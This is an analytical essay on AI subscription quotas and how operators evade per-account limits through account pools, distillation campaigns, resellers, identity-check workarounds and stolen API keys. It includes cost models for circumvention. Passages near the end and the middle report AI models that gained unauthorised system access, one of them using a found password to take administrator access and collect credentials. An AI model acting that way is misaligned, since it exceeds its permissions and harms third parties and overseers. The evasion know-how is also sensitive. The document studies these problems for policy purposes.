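According to announcements collected on the site Codex Resets, several of the resets were tied to user milestones. When the products reached 8 million active users, Sottiaux reset the limits and noted that the five-hour cap was still off, so that people could "discover how ambitious" they can be. Woolf suspected a competitive motive, since several strong rival models had come out in July and subscribers with quota left have less reason to try one.

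Woolf's main complaint was that nobody could plan around the resets. OpenAI mostly announced them through one employee's account on X, and Woolf had been setting phone reminders for when each window ended. A weekly reset on a $100 plan is worth about $25 to someone who has used their whole allowance, but nothing to someone whose allowance is about to refill. If resets became that frequent, Woolf wrote, the quotas "won't matter at all".

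### An allowance of unknown size

Starting in December 2026, OpenAI's Plus, Pro and Business subscribers have a single allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, measured in tokens. Previously, subscribers who exhausted Codex could keep using ChatGPT's reasoning models, which had a separate limit that counted messages (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*). Quick "Instant" chat remains outside the allowance. OpenAI attributes the change to the merging of Work's agent features into the main ChatGPT product, and it expects that most users will not have to wait for a reset more often than before.

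A single count of tokens measures an agent's consumption better than separate counts of messages and tasks. But OpenAI has not published the size of the subscription allowance, so outsiders cannot calculate how many agents it can support, although they can do this for the API.

Providers can also miscount usage. On 25 November OpenAI told subscribers that some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in Codex had used less of their allowance than intended. It had corrected the error, so subscribers might reach their limits sooner at the same price. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, points out that the email omitted the size of the error, its start date and the plans affected. One British subscriber, who had used a donation to buy a £500 Pro plan and was four days from a weekly reset, expected to get substantially less use from it.

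There is much less evidence about Google's subscriptions. In a post on Google's developer forum, *AI Ultra Plan Quota Limits Killed After Latest Update*, a subscriber who worked about twelve hours a day said the plan had felt nearly unlimited until a software update, after which they hit the quota within an hour of returning from a break. This one account doesn't establish that Google changed the limit.

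### Capacity and revenue, or restraint?

If the quotas exist to ration capacity and protect revenue, they should loosen when new chips arrive, tighten when demand surges, and be higher for customers who pay more. If they also exist to restrain autonomous use, they should tighten as agents become more capable, treat unattended work differently from supervised work, and stay in place even when a customer offers more money.

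The record fits the first reading much better. Anthropic raised its limits when it obtained a data centre. OpenAI removed its five-hour cap just after releasing a more capable model, when a company using the cap to restrain autonomy would have been more cautious. The tighter limit on Fable 5 fits either reading, since the model was both powerful and in great demand. But Anthropic cited the demand, and it sold the same model without that limit at API prices.

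Anthropic's complaint about Claude running "24/7 in the background" is the best evidence for the second reading. The paused plan for a separate credit also treated automated use differently. In both cases, though, the customer could continue by paying more, which is hard to reconcile with a safety purpose because paying more does not make a long-running agent safer. Anthropic also objected to sharing and resale as abuse, but the email described the damage as a strain on capacity, not as harm to third parties.

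On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It responded with work on alignment and security and planned an independent review. Anthropic did not mention the incidents when it announced new weekly limits a month later, which suggests that the limits were not a response to them.

OpenAI's automatic safety reviews of what Codex and Work do are free and don't count toward the subscriber's quota, so nobody has a reason to skip them to save tokens. This makes supervision cheaper but doesn't limit how long the agent runs.

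A quota can restrain an agent even if nobody designed it for that purpose. It will stop an agent that loops overnight if the account has no credits. The Forrester analyst's reaction also suggests that metered prices deter some people from running an agent all day. Competition weakens this effect, since OpenAI courted Anthropic's heaviest users when Anthropic tightened its rules. Price also deters hobbyists far more than companies, criminal groups with income or states.

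How well a quota on a cheap plan limits use also depends on how easily someone can get another account. 凤凰网 suggests that OpenAI may have had an unstated reason for restoring the five-hour cap, which was to limit what users could get from cheap throwaway accounts that lasted about a day. Without the cap, such an account could use a whole week's allowance before it stopped working, rather than only a few five-hour windows' worth, and one user joked that these accounts had become five times as valuable. OpenAI has not confirmed this reason. Concern about throwaway accounts would also explain why Anthropic lifted its own cap only for verified subscribers, although EconoTimes does not report that as the reason.

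## One actor with many accounts

Cheap throwaway accounts would weaken every limit described so far, because a person with 200 accounts has 200 separate allowances. A per-account limit restricts an actor's total use only if another account costs more than the extra use is worth to that actor.

### The Sybil attack

In computer science, a Sybil attack is one actor posing as many to get around a rule that applies to each identity. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers cooperate and none controls the others. Such a network may store copies of a file on several machines so that one hostile machine can't destroy it. If the hostile machine can pose as all the others, it may end up holding every copy.

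Douceur proved that a network with no central authority to vouch for identities can't prevent one actor from posing as many, except under conditions that no large system could realistically meet. Two machines in such a network can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something that one machine could not do alone, such as each solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. A machine with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can then pass as ten members. If the network tests newcomers one after another, a single machine can pass any number of times, because it can reuse the same power for each test. If existing members can vouch for new ones, an attacker with enough false identities can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. To prevent false identities, the network would need members of nearly equal power and would have to test them all at once.

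An AI provider is a central authority, since it decides who gets an account, so the proof doesn't rule out a limit per actor. But the provider must still work out which accounts belong to the same person, and it usually relies on somebody else's records, such as those of a phone company or a bank. Douceur warned that a system that borrows identities like this can fail because of an apparently unrelated change elsewhere. For example, if phone numbers become cheap to rent, a provider that uses them to tell customers apart will have weaker limits.

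Payment works like Douceur's puzzle, because a customer with 200 times the money can pay for 200 times as many accounts. A monthly subscription fee is a better test than a single check at sign-up, because the customer has to keep paying it for every account at the same time. API accounts charge only for use, so they have no recurring fee to limit how many a customer holds.

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only certification by a trusted authority could completely eliminate Sybil attacks. The survey adds that Douceur gave no method for making sure each person gets only one certificate. In practice, that takes manual or in-person work, which is expensive at scale, and the authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

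### What a pool of accounts costs

An operator with N accounts, each with a limit of L, can use up to N·L in total. If the provider bans a share d of the accounts each day and each replacement costs c, the operator spends N·d·c a day to keep N accounts. With 200 accounts, a daily ban rate of 5 per cent and replacements at $20 each, the provider bans ten accounts a day and the operator pays $200 to replace them.

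On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, 200 accounts have a combined spending cap of $100,000 a month, about the cost of the attack on HAWK. Maintaining the accounts adds $6,000 a month, or 6 per cent. With a single account at that tier, buying the same amount of inference would take almost 17 years.

An operator who wants a total use of U needs U/L accounts, so upkeep costs U·d·c/L. Lower limits raise this cost by reducing L, better detection by raising d, and identity checks by raising c. The table holds U at $100,000 a month.

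| Change | Accounts needed | Upkeep per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $200 |
| Halve the limit on each account | 400 | $400 |
| Raise the ban rate from 5 to 20 per cent a day | 200 | $800 |
| Raise the cost of a replacement from $20 to $50 | 200 | $500 |
| All three | 400 | $4,000 |

Together, the three changes raise upkeep to $120,000 a month, more than the inference costs, because the terms multiply. No single change brings upkeep close to that amount. A lower limit affects every customer, while a higher ban rate mostly hurts those the provider bans by mistake.

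The calculation overstates how well the provider is protected, because a monthly cap starts afresh with each new account and a small swarm can use up $500 in about half an hour. An operator who drains accounts that quickly and then abandons them pays $20 for every $500 of use, or 4 per cent, and a provider that takes a day to notice is too late to stop it. Lower starting limits and waiting periods both help. At a ban rate of 5 per cent a day, about 21 per cent of accounts would survive the 30-day wait for Google's highest tier. The operator would have to open nearly five accounts for each one that qualified, though fewer if idle accounts are banned less often.

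### The distillation campaigns

The best figures on large pools of accounts come from campaigns to copy a model through distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude and doesn't sell access to it in China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

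| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and the coordination of agents |

The average is about 670 exchanges per account. An account could send that many requests in ten seconds at the 4,000 a minute that Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows for Claude Opus 5.5, and in less than a quarter of an hour at the old limit of 50 a minute. If only the number of requests were limited, one account at today's limit could have sent all 16 million in under three days.

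Spending caps would have required more accounts. If each exchange cost 14.5 cents, as a call did in the earlier example, the total would be about $2.3 million. That is more than 4,600 monthly allowances of $500, but only twelve of $200,000. The operators had far more accounts than this, which suggests that many were meant to replace banned ones rather than to get around the caps. Anthropic similarly says that these networks are so large that they have no single point of failure.

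Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, at least five times the overall figure. Some accounts may have hit their limits while thousands of others were barely used. The figures may also leave out other traffic on the same accounts. In one case, a single proxy network, which passes on requests for many customers, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. At the ban rate and replacement cost used above, a pool of that size would cost $20,000 a day to maintain.

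### Later cases

On 23 April 2026 the White House made the same accusation more broadly. Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, wrote in a memo that the campaigns relied on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" (quoted in ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). The memo commits the administration to sharing information and coordinating defences (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would authorise sanctions. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was unimpressed that the memo promised only to "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable, and expected anything short of an outright ban to have little effect.

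The campaigns continued. In a letter of 10 June, seen by Reuters (2026), Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges and described further campaigns. Dividing exchanges by accounts and days gives a rough idea of how heavily each account was used.

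| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | Under 860 |
| Moonshot, one instance | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |

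Zhipu's average would be about 1,100 if all 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it in those ten days went through the same accounts.

The agent in the earlier example makes 5,760 calls a day, so the average account in every one of these campaigns did less work than one ordinary agent. A cap of 860 requests a day would stop that agent in under four hours. The same cap would barely affect an operator with 25,000 accounts, who could send 3 million requests a day by sending 120 from each. I think the most important result for per-account caps is that no cap high enough for a useful agent would have held these campaigns back.

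When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At $20 an account, replacing the first pool would cost about $100,000, a trivial sum for a company of that size.

### Denials and doubts

Most of the public argument has been about Moonshot. In July, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). His argument is weaker than it sounds, because Fable had been available before July. Uren notes that Anthropic was only restoring access at the start of the month,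 after the government lifted export controls. Still, other researchers also said that the accusation lacked evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusations in September. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and states that Moonshot used Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic wrote in its own September report that the campaigns it has attributed were aimed at its Opus models.

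The number of accounts each actor held matters more here than what they trained on the outputs. Anthropic supplied those counts, decided which accounts belonged together, and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls it already supported. Still, there is independent evidence that such pools of accounts exist. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) criticises both Anthropic and the White House for treating proxy accounts as the design of a few laboratories. It says the accounts belong to a much larger market that also serves students, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. If Qian is right, some of these accounts were also shared by many actors.

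### Linking accounts

A provider that knew which accounts belonged to the same actor could count them as one, reducing their combined limit from N·L to L. Anthropic says linked accounts may share a payment method or be active at the same times, and their request metadata may point to the same network or even the same person. It says it used this metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies sometimes saw the same actors on their own systems.

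Behaviour can also reveal that accounts are linked. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, a harmless request that thousands of people might write. When variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill, coincidence is unlikely. The American agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, as an operator would do to use up a monthly allowance before a ban. They also recommend comparing use with what a subscription would normally support, and correlating activity across providers, since an operator who spreads work over several companies may look unremarkable to each.

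Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. In the earlier example, banning all 200 accounts every 20 days costs the operator $4,000 each time, or an average of $200 a day, the same as individual bans at 5 per cent. But a group ban also interrupts the work, unless the operator has a second pool ready, as Alibaba did. Attribution helps more if it lets the provider recognise the next pool sooner, because that raises d.

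Linking accounts works less well when an operator's requests are mixed with other people's. Qian points out that when a user connects through a proxy, the provider sees the proxy's network address instead of the user's, and that someone could split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests across several accounts. Copying a model is easier to spot than most misuse because it requires huge numbers of similar requests. An intrusion that needs a few thousand varied requests would be much harder to spot.

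### Identity checks

Know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies who its customers are, make each account harder to obtain. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government-issued photo document and a live selfie. TechRadar quotes the company as saying the request might appear when a user tries certain capabilities or during "routine platform integrity checks". Anthropic had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudulent users exploited most. By September its systems could trigger an identity check after signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts whose holders did not provide identification. OpenAI also occasionally asks for a government document and makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*.

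How much this check raises c depends on the price of passing it and how often the provider requires it. Qian found that sellers had met each new control with a paid workaround, including agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete the check, and that replacements for banned accounts could appear within hours. The closest price Qian gives is from another market, where iris scans sold for under $30. If passing Anthropic's check cost $30, checking every account would raise c from $20 to $50, and upkeep for the 200 accounts from $200 to $500 a day. If Anthropic checked only one account in ten, c would average $23 and upkeep would be $230 a day. Qian mentions using Claude from mainland China without triggering a check.

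A genuine passport also doesn't prove that its owner is using the account. Each identity check applies to one person, but the actor may be a company with thousands of employees, each with a valid document.

The checks probably work better against people with less money or patience, such as someone who opens a fourth account to dodge a weekly quota. They should also hinder an agent that tries to get more inference by opening accounts itself. The agent can fill in a form, but it needs a human accomplice or a convincing fake to pass a live selfie check. Qian reports that criminals have already passed remote face checks with fakes, so this obstacle may not last.

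### What the checks cost honest customers

Because honest accounts vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, even an accurate detector flags many honest accounts. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts and 20,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and one in a thousand of the honest ones. It would flag 18,000 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged accounts would be honest.

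The best argument for identity checks is that banning every flagged account would shut out 10,000 honest customers, most of whom could get back in if the provider asked for a document instead. Anthropic defended its June privacy policy change this way. A spokesperson said the checks applied to a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic says users can try again if their photo is blurred or their document has expired.

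Identity checks require innocent people to hand over sensitive data. Anthropic's policy covers a scan of the identity document, a selfie and a template of the face's geometry. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reports concern about the biometric data in particular. Persona, an outside company, holds the images. Anthropic says it views them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them or train models on them. These limits are sensible, but if the data is stolen, a customer can't replace their face as they could a card number. The risk is worse for people whom sellers recruit to pass checks. Qian warns that criminals could reuse their faces to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

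Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that users complained in October that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. It doesn't offer Claude in Russia, but a Russian passport doesn't show where its holder lives. If Anthropic treated the passport as proof of residence, the identity check excluded people it was supposed to clear.

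Checking every customer would impose these costs on all of them, but raise an operator's upkeep only from 6 to 15 per cent of the value of the inference. Checking only customers who want heavy use looks better, and Anthropic partly does this by lifting the five-hour cap only for verified Ultra subscribers. If unverified API accounts could each spend $50 a month, an operator would need 2,000 accounts to get $100,000 of inference a month without passing any checks. Upkeep would be $2,000 a day, or 60 per cent of the value of the inference, and most light users would never have to show a passport.

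## Resold and stolen access

Many of the accounts in such pools are held by resellers, who sell their use to people who never opened an account. The provider meters the reseller, and the buyer faces only the reseller's terms. Suppose a reseller spreads the requests of 5,000 buyers over 200 accounts, each with a monthly cap of $500. Each account then mixes many people's requests, and the provider has no separate count of any one buyer's use. A single buyer could use the pool's entire monthly $100,000 if the reseller allowed it.

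Resellers do ration their buyers. Qian reports that some divide a $200 Claude subscription among several people and give each an hourly token quota. Buyers who prepay also have a kind of hard cap, because service stops when the balance runs out, which would stop an agent looping overnight. But resellers set these limits to protect their own supply, and can sell a bigger allowance to anyone who wants one.

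If a reseller passes requests on to the genuine model, the American provider still processes every one and can refuse a dangerous request because of its content. Qian therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the operator of the proxy, not the provider, controls inference for these users. But the provider no longer knows who is asking or what else they have asked, and a limit per actor depends on knowing this.

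### Whose account, and whose bill

Some resale is legitimate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), and platforms such as OpenRouter openly route customers' requests to many developers' models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, distinguish these documented channels from what they call shadow APIs. A documented channel discloses where it sends requests, belongs to an identifiable company, and serves only the regions the developer allows. A shadow API sells access through its own credentials, hides the route and bypasses the regional restrictions.

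| Route | Who holds the account | Who pays for the use | What limits the person using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised intermediary | The user, with the intermediary | The user | The intermediary's quotas |
| Unauthorised reseller | The reseller | The reseller, out of what buyers pay | The reseller's terms |
| Broker of unused credits | The original customer | The original customer, or nobody if the credits were free | Whatever remains of that customer's allowance |
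| Thief of an API key | The victim | The victim | The victim's limits |

Credit brokers find buyers for allowances that their owners will not use. Suppose a start-up has $10,000 of promotional credit that expires in a month but needs only $2,000. It can sell the other $8,000 for $1,600 rather than let it expire, and the buyer pays a fifth of the list price. Total spending stays within the provider's $10,000 cap, but the provider set that cap for a different customer. Brokers also undermine flat fees, which assume that most subscribers leave much of their quota unused.

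These categories overlap in practice. Qian lists unused quota and accounts bought with stolen cards among the same resellers' sources, so buyers may not know which kind of access they have.

### The market in China

The best-described market serves China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused service to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions. Chinese developers reach Claude through "transfer stations", servers outside China that forward their requests as if they came from the server's location and return the answers.

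Besides students, hobbyists and programmers, the buyers Qian describes include professors, and companies that use the model internally or build it into their own products. Some buyers are resellers who buy in bulk and sell to individuals. Buyers are attracted partly by price and partly by convenience, since they need neither a foreign bank card nor a VPN (software that hides a user's location).

Resellers operate fairly openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026), a Lawfare article co-written with Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao, adds that resellers advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take yuan through WeChat or Alipay.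 China forbids AI services that have not registered and passed a security assessment. Qian finds that small resellers mostly escape punishment but that the risk rises as the business grows, which may help explain why there are so many small ones.

The usual price is one yuan for use that Anthropic lists at one dollar. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of roughly 86 per cent. Qian gives a range of 70 to 90 per cent. The headline of 안's *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓* (2026), a ZDNet Korea column about The Information's report, gives the price as a tenth of the list price.

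Few sellers run the whole business. Some supply accounts, others supply the phone numbers or payment cards behind them, and transfer stations connect these suppliers with customers. Qian considers this arrangement resilient because when a provider shuts down one station, that station's suppliers and customers remain.

### What a discount does to a spending limit

At a tenth of the list price, $1,000 buys use that would otherwise cost $10,000. The cached agent in the earlier example, which costs about $835 a day at list price, could run for 12 days instead of 29 hours. The fraudster whose conversations cost 80 cents each at list price could hold 12,500 of them instead of 1,250.

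Access resold at a tenth of the provider's price weakens spending limits. A provider's $500 cap applies to each of the reseller's accounts, not to the buyer. The discount also lets a hobbyist who couldn't afford to run an agent all day buy ten times as much usage with the same income. Similarly, an operator's own $1,000 budget permits ten times the activity the operator may have intended. A budget set in tokens would avoid this problem, provided the reseller counts them honestly.

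The real discount can be much smaller than the advertised one. According to Qian, stations that switch often between accounts lose the benefit of prompt caching, so buyers pay the full rate for history that would otherwise be nearly free. In the earlier example, a call costs 14.5 cents at the official price with 90 per cent caching and 55 cents without caching. A buyer who pays a tenth of list price for the uncached call pays 5.5 cents, which saves 62 per cent rather than the advertised 90. At 30 per cent of list price, the call costs 16.5 cents, more than the official price with caching, so the more expensive resellers may not save money for long-running agents.

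### Where the discount comes from

Chinese developers describe reselling access as "one fish, three meals" because the reseller can earn from the same customer in three ways. It buys access cheaply and marks it up, may deliver less than the customer paid for, and may sell records of the customer's activity.

Cheap access comes from free trial credit, other people's leftover quota, discounts for companies and universities, and flat-fee subscriptions that several buyers share. Qian adds accounts opened with stolen cards, which cost the reseller almost nothing, but notes that their share of the supply is hard to verify.

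Subscriptions matter most for the present question, because here the provider's quota affects the resale price directly. Let F be the monthly fee, c the cost of obtaining the account, V the value of a full month's allowance at API prices, and s the share of it that the reseller manages to sell before a ban. The reseller breaks even when its price, as a share of list, is

p = (F + c)/(s·V).

Suppose the fee is $200, the account costs $20 to obtain and the allowance is worth $4,000. If the reseller sells the whole allowance, p is 5.5 per cent. If the provider bans the account after the reseller has sold a quarter of it, p rises to 22 per cent, and if the provider also halves the allowance, p rises to 44 per cent. At 44 per cent, $1,000 buys about $2,270 of listed use, compared with $18,200 at 5.5 per cent. A subscription quota can therefore restrain people who buy resold access, by raising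 the price they pay.

Qian believes resellers need the third source of income to charge as little as a tenth of the list price. Under the formula, a subscription alone could be enough if the reseller can sell more than $2,200 of usage from it each month, valued at list prices. Anthropic doesn't publish what its allowances are worth, so it's hard to tell whether Qian is right.

The records are valuable in any case. A programming agent's log is good material for training another model because it contains the problem, the model's steps and often a solution that a person has checked. According to Qian, several Chinese developers have said that the markup only attracts customers and that the profit comes from the logs. Qian treats the systematic sale of logs as unverified, though collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate openly.

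The same records might deter some dangerous customers. Someone planning a crime through a transfer station has to show the whole plan to an unknown operator, who could sell it or use it for blackmail. This deterrent is weak because it works only on careful people, but the provider's own metering doesn't deter even them once the transfer station hides who they are.

### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

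Zhang and colleagues' audit, first released in March 2026, is the most careful test of what these services deliver. They began with 2,113 papers that had public code, from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for code containing those services' addresses and repeated the search until they found no new services.

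This method found 17 services, which appeared in 187 papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time of writing. The method finds services through traces that researchers leave in public code, so it provides little information about sellers who deal only with programmers on Taobao.

The team tested three of the 17, chosen because they were popular, were open to the public and offered the right models. They tried eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each one, for a total of 24 combinations. They ran each benchmark three times and compared the results with those from the developer's own API.

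The researchers also tried to identify the models by fingerprinting. They sent a set of specially designed questions, compared the answers with those of known models, and picked the closest match. In a trial with models whose identity they knew, the method was right 96 per cent of the time.

Eleven of the 24 combinations matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the right model only loosely. At two services, the supposed GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. At the third, the supposed GPT-4o-mini looked like the even smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

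Not all of the eleven look like cheating. Four matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply. The method may have misidentified these models, or the service may have routed requests carelessly. Six matched a clearly weaker or cheaper model, so a quarter of the 24 is a fairer estimate of the swaps that would benefit the seller. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match is evidence of which model was used but doesn't prove it, and that it can't establish what the operator intended.

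The most quoted result comes from MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through Google's API and about 37.00 per cent through the resellers. The team tested only three services, and the fingerprint for this model was correct at all three, though Qian cites the result as evidence of model swapping across 17 audited services. The lower score may have another cause, such as a changed setting or a shortened answer. The three services agreed with the official answers at almost the same rate, between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent, which suggests a shared cause, but the team could not identify it.

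Performance also varied a lot between services. One averaged only 2.64 percentage points below the official APIs on mathematics and science. Another scored 40 points lower on a mathematics competition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, again with a correct fingerprint. A swapped model can be hard to notice on some tests. Qwen2.5-7B scored almost as well as GPT-4o-mini on a set of difficult science questions (42.93 per cent against 44.61), but much worse on the mathematics competition (3.33 per cent against 14.44).

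Resellers offering cheap access may therefore be supplying a different model from the one advertised, and $10,000 of use at list prices could be worth far less to the buyer. This substitution is a real obstacle for an operator who needs the strongest model, for instance to look for flaws in software. It is a much smaller obstacle to mass fraud, for which a weaker model is probably good enough. It is also an unreliable restraint, because a serious buyer can test several services and keep the one that works. All of the models in the audit are now old, so its results may not hold for resellers of current ones.

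### Stolen keys

A thief who copies an API key uses the victim's account at the victim's expense. The provider still counts the thief's requests but attributes them to the victim. The thief is limited by whatever cap applies to that key.

In May 2024 Sysdig, a cloud-security company, described attackers who had stolen the credentials for a victim's cloud account and tried them on ten AI services. Sysdig called the practice "LLMjacking" and found signs that the attackers meant to sell the access. Its worst-case estimate was that the victim could have lost more than $46,000 a day if the attackers had used everything the account's rate limits allowed. Those limits were 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions. At an average of 1.6 cents per thousand tokens, that comes to $8 a minute per region, or $46,080 a day for all four.

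Limits have risen a great deal since then, and so has the potential loss. A thief with a key from OpenAI's top tier could use up the $200,000 monthly allowance in eight hours and twenty minutes, as calculated earlier. Reselling that use at a tenth of the list price would bring in $20,000, a tenth of what the victim would lose. A key from a new account, which is capped at $500, would bring in at most $50 at the same discount.

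As with a hijacked agent, the victim's spending cap limits the attacker, and a thief with only an ordinary key can't change it. A company that expects to spend $2,000 a month and sets its cap at $3,000 limits the theft to a small fraction of what its tier allows. But once the thief reaches the cap, the company's own agents stop too.

An agent might also take credentials on its own initiative. Anthropic's stock-market filing, quoted in van Ess (2026), *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, describes an early version of a model that could not abort an impossible task. It used a password it had found to get administrator access to another organisation's system, then collected more credentials. Anthropic found no evidence that it was pursuing goals beyond its task. If one of those credentials had been a key to a model, the agent would have had access to inference outside its own budget,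 billed to someone else.

### What Anthropic earned from customers who broke its rules

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers "in violation of our usage policy or commercial terms". It recorded this revenue before restricting or closing their accounts.

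Van Ess applied those percentages to the $16.3 billion that Anthropic reported for the first half of the year and got at least $814 million. An amendment on 2 November put revenue for the first nine months at $33.242 billion and repeated the 5% to 7% range, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). At those rates, flagged customers accounted for about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

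Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, nearly 8,000 a day, under its rules on use, commercial and consumer terms, and supported regions. These bans should not all be treated as resale, since the total would also include spammers and hackers with ordinary accounts. Anthropic did not identify the customers.

The range isn't an upper limit on resale either, because it includes only the customers Anthropic had caught, and revenue is a poor measure of resold use. If a reseller gets $4,000 of use at list prices from a $200 subscription, Anthropic records only $200 in revenue. Free trial credit brings in no revenue. Resale could therefore be a small part of the flagged revenue and still account for a large amount of agent activity.

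Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September and expects the share to shrink, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). It also warned that customers may return through new accounts. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes that Anthropic also admits in the filing that third parties have got round its controls.

Anthropic said that enforcement could reduce revenue and growth but did not estimate by how much. Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter. As a rough upper bound for the flagged customers, if 7 per cent of that revenue came from rule-breakers and Anthropic had lost all of that 7 per cent, growth would still have been 36 per cent. Profit would fall by less than revenue, because Anthropic would no longer have to serve these customers, and it sometimes rents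 expensive short-term capacity to meet demand. Banning a heavily shared subscription might even save money. Anthropic has an incentive not to enforce its rules, but a weaker one than the $2 billion figure suggests.

### Going after the resellers

Feldman and co-authors argue that selling this access to China is illegal and that Washington already has the tools to act against the resellers. Export controls are an obvious candidate, but when the Commerce Department restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer until the government lifted the restrictions. A measure against resellers would have to be much narrower. It might name particular companies, or require providers to control access more tightly, a possibility that Anthropic's filing lists among its risks.

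Tracing payments could also help disrupt the market. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) finds that cryptocurrency helps the market function. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but traceable payments could lead investigators to the suppliers of accounts. They would be less useful for finding buyers, who can pay in yuan through Chinese companies that American authorities can't easily compel to cooperate.

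Jurisdiction is a more general obstacle. An American court can do little to a tenant of an office building in Haidian, and Qian sees little desire in Beijing to cut Chinese developers off from American models. A further objection is that Qian found paid workarounds for each new control. Making access harder creates a profitable business for anyone who can make it easier again, as China's internet censorship did for VPN sellers.

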